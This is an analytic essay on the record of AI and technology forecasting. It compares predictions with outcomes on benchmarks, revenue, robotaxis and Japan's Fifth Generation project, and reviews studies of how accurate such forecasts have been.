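Skilled forecasters made the same mistake. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the site Hypermind. Superforecasters predicted scores for June 2022 on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests.

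| Test | Score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | 13% | 50% |

On MATH, the forecasters expected a gain of 6 percentage points, and the gain was 43. They had thought a score of even 20% extremely unlikely. The paper that introduced the test had encouraged pessimism by reporting that scores rose very slowly with model size, so progress would need better algorithms. This was partly right, since Google's Minerva, which set the record, was a large language model but also had extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than the contest's. His 2022 forecasts for the following July were much better, and both results fell near the middle of the ranges he gave.

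The forecasting site Metaculus covers a wider set of questions. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based only on how often similar events had happened, by 0.88 points on the AI questions and 1.25 points on all questions. Its users therefore knew something about AI's near future, but less than they knew about other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder.

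### Have the errors continued?

In October 2026, Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Several came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
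| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

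The task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. Todd's forecasts for the two tests were above the panel's average, so most of the panel made larger errors than he did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, which was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set of problems then in use.

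Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He attributes his own errors partly to thinking of gains in percentage points. When scores double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% implies a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had seen it as a gain of 2 points, which would take 10% only to 12%. He also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, but it did not.

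People who ran AI companies mostly erred in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. Todd thinks what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. The misses listed by AI Forecast Ledger include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, both for 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its count of one success in five is a poor estimate of their general accuracy.

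*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures but underestimated how much the leading company would earn. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

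Some forecasts for 2025 were roughly right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose median answers were about right on tests, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Participants expected human-level AI by about 2030, much earlier than most researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The short time span may have helped, because a wrong growth rate leads to a smaller error over one year than over five.

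Forecasters have therefore continued to underestimate AI where it was already ahead of forecasts, in programming, mathematics and revenue. Todd's comparison has no figures for robots or self-driving cars, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters have become too pessimistic about those as well. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

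### Why chat and programming came first

Mistakes do less harm in a conversation than on a road. A chatbot's user can ask again, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a car's mistake may kill somebody. Banks also have reason to be careful about what a machine does with a customer's account, which may help explain the slow progress of phone banking. Laundry doesn't fit this explanation. A robot that drops a shirt does no harm, so if harmful mistakes were the main obstacle, laundry robots should have arrived years before self-driving taxis.

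A lack of data better explains the slow progress on laundry. People had written billions of pages of text and published huge amounts of code before anyone trained a language model, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people handle cloth. Minerva's jump on MATH also came after training on more scientific and mathematical text. But the total amount of data cannot explain the slow progress in driving or radiology. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software switched on, and hospitals hold enormous archives of scans with a specialist's report attached. A system can have data on millions of ordinary journeys and very little on the situations that matter most for safety. Waymo's staff still have to help with unusual events, for example by telling a car that the traffic lights are dark because of a power cut.

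Physical machines also take longer to spread once they work. A new version of a chatbot can reach every user on the day of its release, whereas each new robotaxi city needs cars, depots, staff and a local government that will tolerate occasional traffic jams. But physical products can spread widely if the job is narrow and mistakes do little damage. A company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. His present company's robots work in warehouses and factories without remote operators, and anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it. Radiology is the opposite case, because AI can read scans without a body but still has not replaced radiologists.

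Existing software gave chat and programming another advantage. Anyone with a browser could open ChatGPT, and programming assistants could run inside the editors that programmers already used. Voice assistants had an even better starting position, since millions of homes had a smart speaker before GPT-3 existed, but ChatGPT reached the public before Amazon or its rivals brought a language model to those homes. Easy distribution did little for an assistant until it could hold a useful conversation.

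The difficulty of checking the AI's work fits more of these cases than any other single explanation. Reading an essay is quicker than writing one, and testing a program is often quicker than writing it, so AI saves time even when it makes mistakes. A radiologist who has to examine every scan again saves much less. A passenger cannot usefully check a car's decisions at all, so Waymo had to make its cars reliable, with remote staff to support them, before it could sell rides. Translation is the exception. Many people use it because they cannot read the original, so they cannot check the result, but they find a rough translation better than none.

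## Which kinds of structural forecast failed, and why

Most forecasts made around 2020 rested on one of seven kinds of reasoning. The table gives the main example of each, with grades for direction, mechanism and date.

| Reasoning | Main example | Direction | Mechanism | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method will stall on a named weakness | Marcus: deep learning will not learn to reason without symbols | Wrong | Disputed | Wrong |
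| A method will lose its lead because its predecessors did | Domingos: every decade has had its own technique | Wrong | None given | Wrong so far |
| The current showcase will become the main line | Game-playing agents will lead to general AI | Wrong until 2024, disputed since | Partly right | None given |
| Products will follow the way engineers divide tasks | Drexler: many separate AI services | Partly right | Mostly wrong | None given |
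| Developers will adopt the approach with the best theory | Russell: machines that are unsure what people want | Partly right | Wrong so far | None given |
| A measured trend will continue | Kaplan and colleagues: prediction error will keep falling with scale | Right | Partly wrong | None given |
| Something new will come, unspecified | Brooks: a "next big thing" beyond deep learning by 2027 | Not met so far | None given | Right if LLMs count |

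### Why some reasoning worked better

People who predicted that deep learning would stall usually named a real weakness. Marcus, for example, was right that GPT-2 could not keep track of a simple situation. But such a forecast comes true only if every attempt to fix the weakness fails, including attempts nobody has thought of yet. Publicising a weakness also encourages people to work on it, as Chollet's ARC test did when it drew hundreds of teams. Chollet's own forecast held up longer than Marcus's because it covered only the techniques that existed in 2019. Brown and colleagues did better still. They wrote that prediction alone would probably hit limits, but they also listed ways round those limits, and developers later used several of them.

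Domingos extrapolated from a historical list of five consecutive changes of technique. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating whether an unbroken run will continue, gives (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or an 86% chance of another change. So even someone who trusted the pattern completely should have given neural networks a one-in-seven chance of keeping their lead. A bigger problem was that the pattern didn't explain why each technique had lost its lead, so nobody could check whether the same thing was happening to deep learning. In 2020, larger networks were still getting steadily better.

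Spectacular demonstrations mislead forecasters because researchers choose problems that suit their methods. Supporters of game-playing agents expected RL to carry over from Dota 2 to real-world tasks, but most of those tasks lack the score and simulator that Dota 2 has.

Drexler expected AI to consist of separate services partly because engineers divide a big job into parts they can build and test one at a time. That makes sense when every part takes a lot of work to build, but pretraining made it easy to adapt one model to many uses.

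Russell arguably had the best theory of how to give AI systems their objectives, but only small experiments to support it. Developers tend to adopt what works on the systems they already have, and OpenAI could apply RLHF to GPT-3, even though RLHF came with fewer guarantees.

Kaplan and colleagues succeeded because they forecast the same quantity they had measured, and the next step needed more money rather than a new idea. Companies can also help a trend continue by believing in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. Scaling laws probably had a similar effect once companies started to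 plan training runs around them. Trend forecasts are much weaker when the forecaster has to convert one quantity into another, as Cotra did when she used progress on image classifiers to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

Brooks's forecast of an unspecified "next big thing" was the least likely of the seven to fail. AI has often had a new favourite technique, so another was likely to appear within five years. But because the forecast did not say what the technique would be, it could not have helped anyone in 2018 to choose what to work on.

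### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Between 1982 and 1992, the Japanese government backed a paradigm forecast by investing ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) in the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The project planned to build large parallel computers for AI and program them in logic.

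In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, it can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother from a rule that defines grandmothers and the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father. The organisers proposed in *Aim of the Project* that such inference, applied to large stores of knowledge, would be at the core of future computing.

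The project's designers ran into trouble when they tried to combine logic with parallel hardware. They started from Prolog, which looks for an answer by trying one rule and, if that fails, going back to try another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that this backtracking was too complicated to combine with many processes running at once, so the designers left it out. In their new language, the computer used the first rule whose opening condition held and ignored the others. The project kept the notation of logic but gave up much of the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

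On 4 June 1992, as the Fifth Generation project was ending, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised it in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* for demonstrating that logic was a "uniform and efficient framework" for designing machines and software together. The next day the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The newspaper explained that the chosen path had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had moved in another direction by 1992. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

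As with Russell's proposal, a good theory did not lead companies to adopt the approach. The organisers were right that AI would run on large parallel computers, but these machines multiply numbers for neural networks rather than draw logical conclusions. The forecast also persuaded rivals in the United States, where companies formed a research consortium in response and the Defense Department began a large programme that included tanks meant to navigate by themselves.

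The expertise people gained from the project is a good argument for funding research, but it does not make the forecast right. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with valuable expertise in computer architecture, parallel computing and programming languages, and the *New York Times* thought it had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

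Larger studies usually take a list of forecasts and count how many came true. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Four to ten senior US Army scientists scored each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or started to use it, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76.

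Kott and Perconti compare this with studies by Fye and colleagues, by Albright, and by Parente and Anderson-Parente, whose results differ widely. Two online collections add to the range. Luu's *futurist predictions* grades well-known futurists strictly on what they wrote, and HN Predictions' *The Ledger* covers forecasts by users of Hacker News, a technology forum.

| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Share correct |
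|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts at least 11 years ahead | Event happens close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Albright | Forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 | Judged correct | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care, 30 years ahead | Event happens, or fails to happen, as predicted | 72% |
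| Luu | Ray Kurzweil's, on computing and society | True as written | 7% |
| HN Predictions | 5,807 forecasts by forum users | Checked against public sources | 41% |

Much of this variation comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time span, so an event forecast for 25 years ahead had to happen between about 17 and 33 years later. If it happened after ten years, they would have marked the forecast as failed, whereas Kott and Perconti would have accepted it. The scoring affects Kurzweil's record even more. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Luu rated 59 predictions from the list Diamandis had cited and found four that were right as written. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky judged three science-fiction writers more favorably, but he admitted that there is no clear benchmark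 for a good record.

Two of these studies, despite scoring forecasts differently, found that forecasts about information technology do better than forecasts about physical things. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright suggested that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This fits the success of measured trends around 2020 and the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars, but not the surprise over language models. Under Kott and Perconti's scoring rule, a researcher who expected an ability in 2027 would get full marks if it arrived in 2022, so the rule hides the kind of error that AI researchers made most often.

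Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which is a more serious limitation. Under their rule, a forecaster who in 2019 listed driverless taxis, software that reads medical scans and warehouse robots would by now score three out of three, even though missing ChatGPT matters more in a paradigm forecast than getting those three right.

Two of the futurists Luu discusses went wrong when forecasting from trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the true rate at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration, so Kurzweil was hardly extrapolating from a measured trend. In 1998 Patrick Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded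 that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. The price was not enough to predict what people would want, just as a language model's loss was not enough to predict that people would want a chatbot.

The better forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subject in detail. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his 2004 predictions right by the same strict standard. Kokotajlo's success with *What 2026 Looks Like* fits this pattern, since people inside the leading laboratories found his story unsurprising. But Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory after the futurists had done badly, and admits that this introduces bias. Detailed knowledge was also not enough for Marcus, Sutton or LeCun, who knew AI far better than most people.

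### Predictions about AI itself

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities, from a collection that began in 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. About 36% of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which suggests many people were choosing a comfortable distance rather than estimating a date.

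Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and some people, including Brooks and Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong counted again, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ. Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026, without the correction.

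Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better. Grind is progress from large amounts of work and money, and people can often forecast it fairly well. Insight is progress from an unexpected idea, which is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a major problem. Kaplan and colleagues forecast grind, while Brooks forecast an insight without saying what it would be. Armstrong and Sotala warned that a forecast based on grind is only as reliable as the argument that no insight is needed. Nobody had made that argument conclusively in 2020, so supporters of scaling were taking a risk. Developers did turn out to need some new ideas, such as training on checkable rewards.

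Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined five famous AI predictions, including those of the original Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. But models can still be wrong, and most of the error in the date Cotra's model forecast came from one poorly researched input.

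Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods of forecasting language models' scores by fitting them to older models and then predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models. The best methods estimated a model's general ability from its release date and then its test scores from that ability. Their typical error was 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 12 for predicting scores directly from training computation. The team then forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. They thought this might be too low, because they had left out the extra computation that reasoning models use. It was slightly too high, since Anthropic had reported just over 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

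This accuracy is impressive given how much training methods had changed. But release dates don't cause progress, so the method works as long as developers keep up the pace, by whatever means. It therefore gives a good idea of how capable systems will be, but not of how they will work. Trend forecasts have an advantage partly because many of them avoid the structural question. Kaplan and colleagues took more of a risk by telling developers what to enlarge, and their advice on that was wrong.

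### Brooks's four time scales

Forecasters can also go wrong by confusing one stage of a technology's life with another. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) distinguishes four stages, each with its own speed.

| Stage | Usual length, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to solid laboratory demonstrations | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about 60 years to lead to LLMs |
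| Hype | No fixed length, but it can start within months | San Francisco buses had no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 and were full of them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991 and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Change to the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

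Self-driving cars fit this account well. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In 2026 Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a small fraction of the cars there. The 2012 ride was a demonstration, and it was a mistake to infer from it that robotaxis would soon be deployed everywhere.

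LLMs fit the 20-year rule less well, and if deployment means ordinary people using a product, they broke it by a wide margin. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and chatbots now have billions. Linux is a poor comparison because most people never had a reason to install an operating system, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT. The slow part, getting phones and internet connections to billions of people, was already done.

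Brooks was thinking mainly of businesses, which have to change how they work before they benefit from new software, and the evidence there is more favourable to him. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial from 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found that AI tools had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Both results predate today's agents, so they are weak evidence about 2026, but they show that a tool can spread much faster than its benefits.

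It is too early to test the 50-year rule for the economy. Electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction, so small effects now are consistent with very large ones later. The rule for research is hard to test because the result depends on where the count starts. ChatGPT came 79 years after the first mathematical model of a neuron, but only five years after the transformer. Brooks adds that people declared neural networks dead many times during those 79 years, so forecasts that a method will stall have a poor record.

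When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the old mistake of believing that "this time is different". People have often made that mistake, but Brooks based his rules on a handful of examples he chose himself, and the public's adoption of chatbots is already an exception to one of them.

### One outcome behind most of the grades

The success of LLMs counts against Marcus, Domingos, the supporters of game-playing agents, Drexler and Brooks's phrase "beyond deep learning" all at once. Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related results is worth. If each of n results has the same correlation ρ with every other, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent results:

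n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the five failed forecasts count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent failures. The 0.8 is invented, because nobody can measure the real correlation from a single history. But any high correlation gives a similar result, so the five failures count as much closer to one independent failure than to five.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model of history by imagining that events had gone slightly differently. If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 in 2020, another company could have acted on the measurements by Kaplan and colleagues a few years later, so the trend forecast passes that test. But if people had put far less writing online, developers would have run short of text much earlier. Agents trained in simulations, or Marcus's hybrids, might then have led, and the people who had predicted this would have looked far-sighted. Scaling succeeded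 partly because so much text was available online, which had little to do with anyone's theory of intelligence.

The forecasts that people still discuss are also an unrepresentative sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to appear in print. Successful forecasts are also easier to remember. Branwen's essay is famous because scaling worked, but few people remember anyone who extended a promising curve in 2020 that soon flattened. Trend forecasts may therefore look better in this record than they would in a complete one.

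Deadlines also distort the count. On the Hacker News list, 162 of the 169 graded forecasts with a 2029 deadline came true, presumably because graders can record a success as soon as it happens but must wait until the deadline to record most failures. Forecasts without a deadline, such as LeCun's about world models, have no date by which they must be counted as failures.

The division into seven kinds of reasoning is also vulnerable to hindsight, because several forecasts fit more than one kind and a person who already knows the results can put each doubtful case where it suits the pattern. Marcus argued from a theory as well as a named weakness. Cotra combined measured trends with a picture of general AI drawn from the prominent demonstrations of the time. A fairer test would be to classify today's forecasts now and grade them later.

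The paradigm may still change. Sarma and colleagues report that some people expect today's methods to reach human-level AI by the early 2030s, while others expect deep learning to meet fundamental limits and a new paradigm to replace it, perhaps in the 2050s. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that language models will have used up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Anyone who predicts a slowdown for that reason is arguing as Marcus did in 2020, by pointing to a real weakness and assuming that nobody will get round it. If developers replace the missing text with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, this kind of forecast will have failed again, on a question that GPT-3's success did not settle. If progress slows sharply instead, it will seem much more likely that such forecasts did poorly around 2020 because of circumstances particular to that decade.
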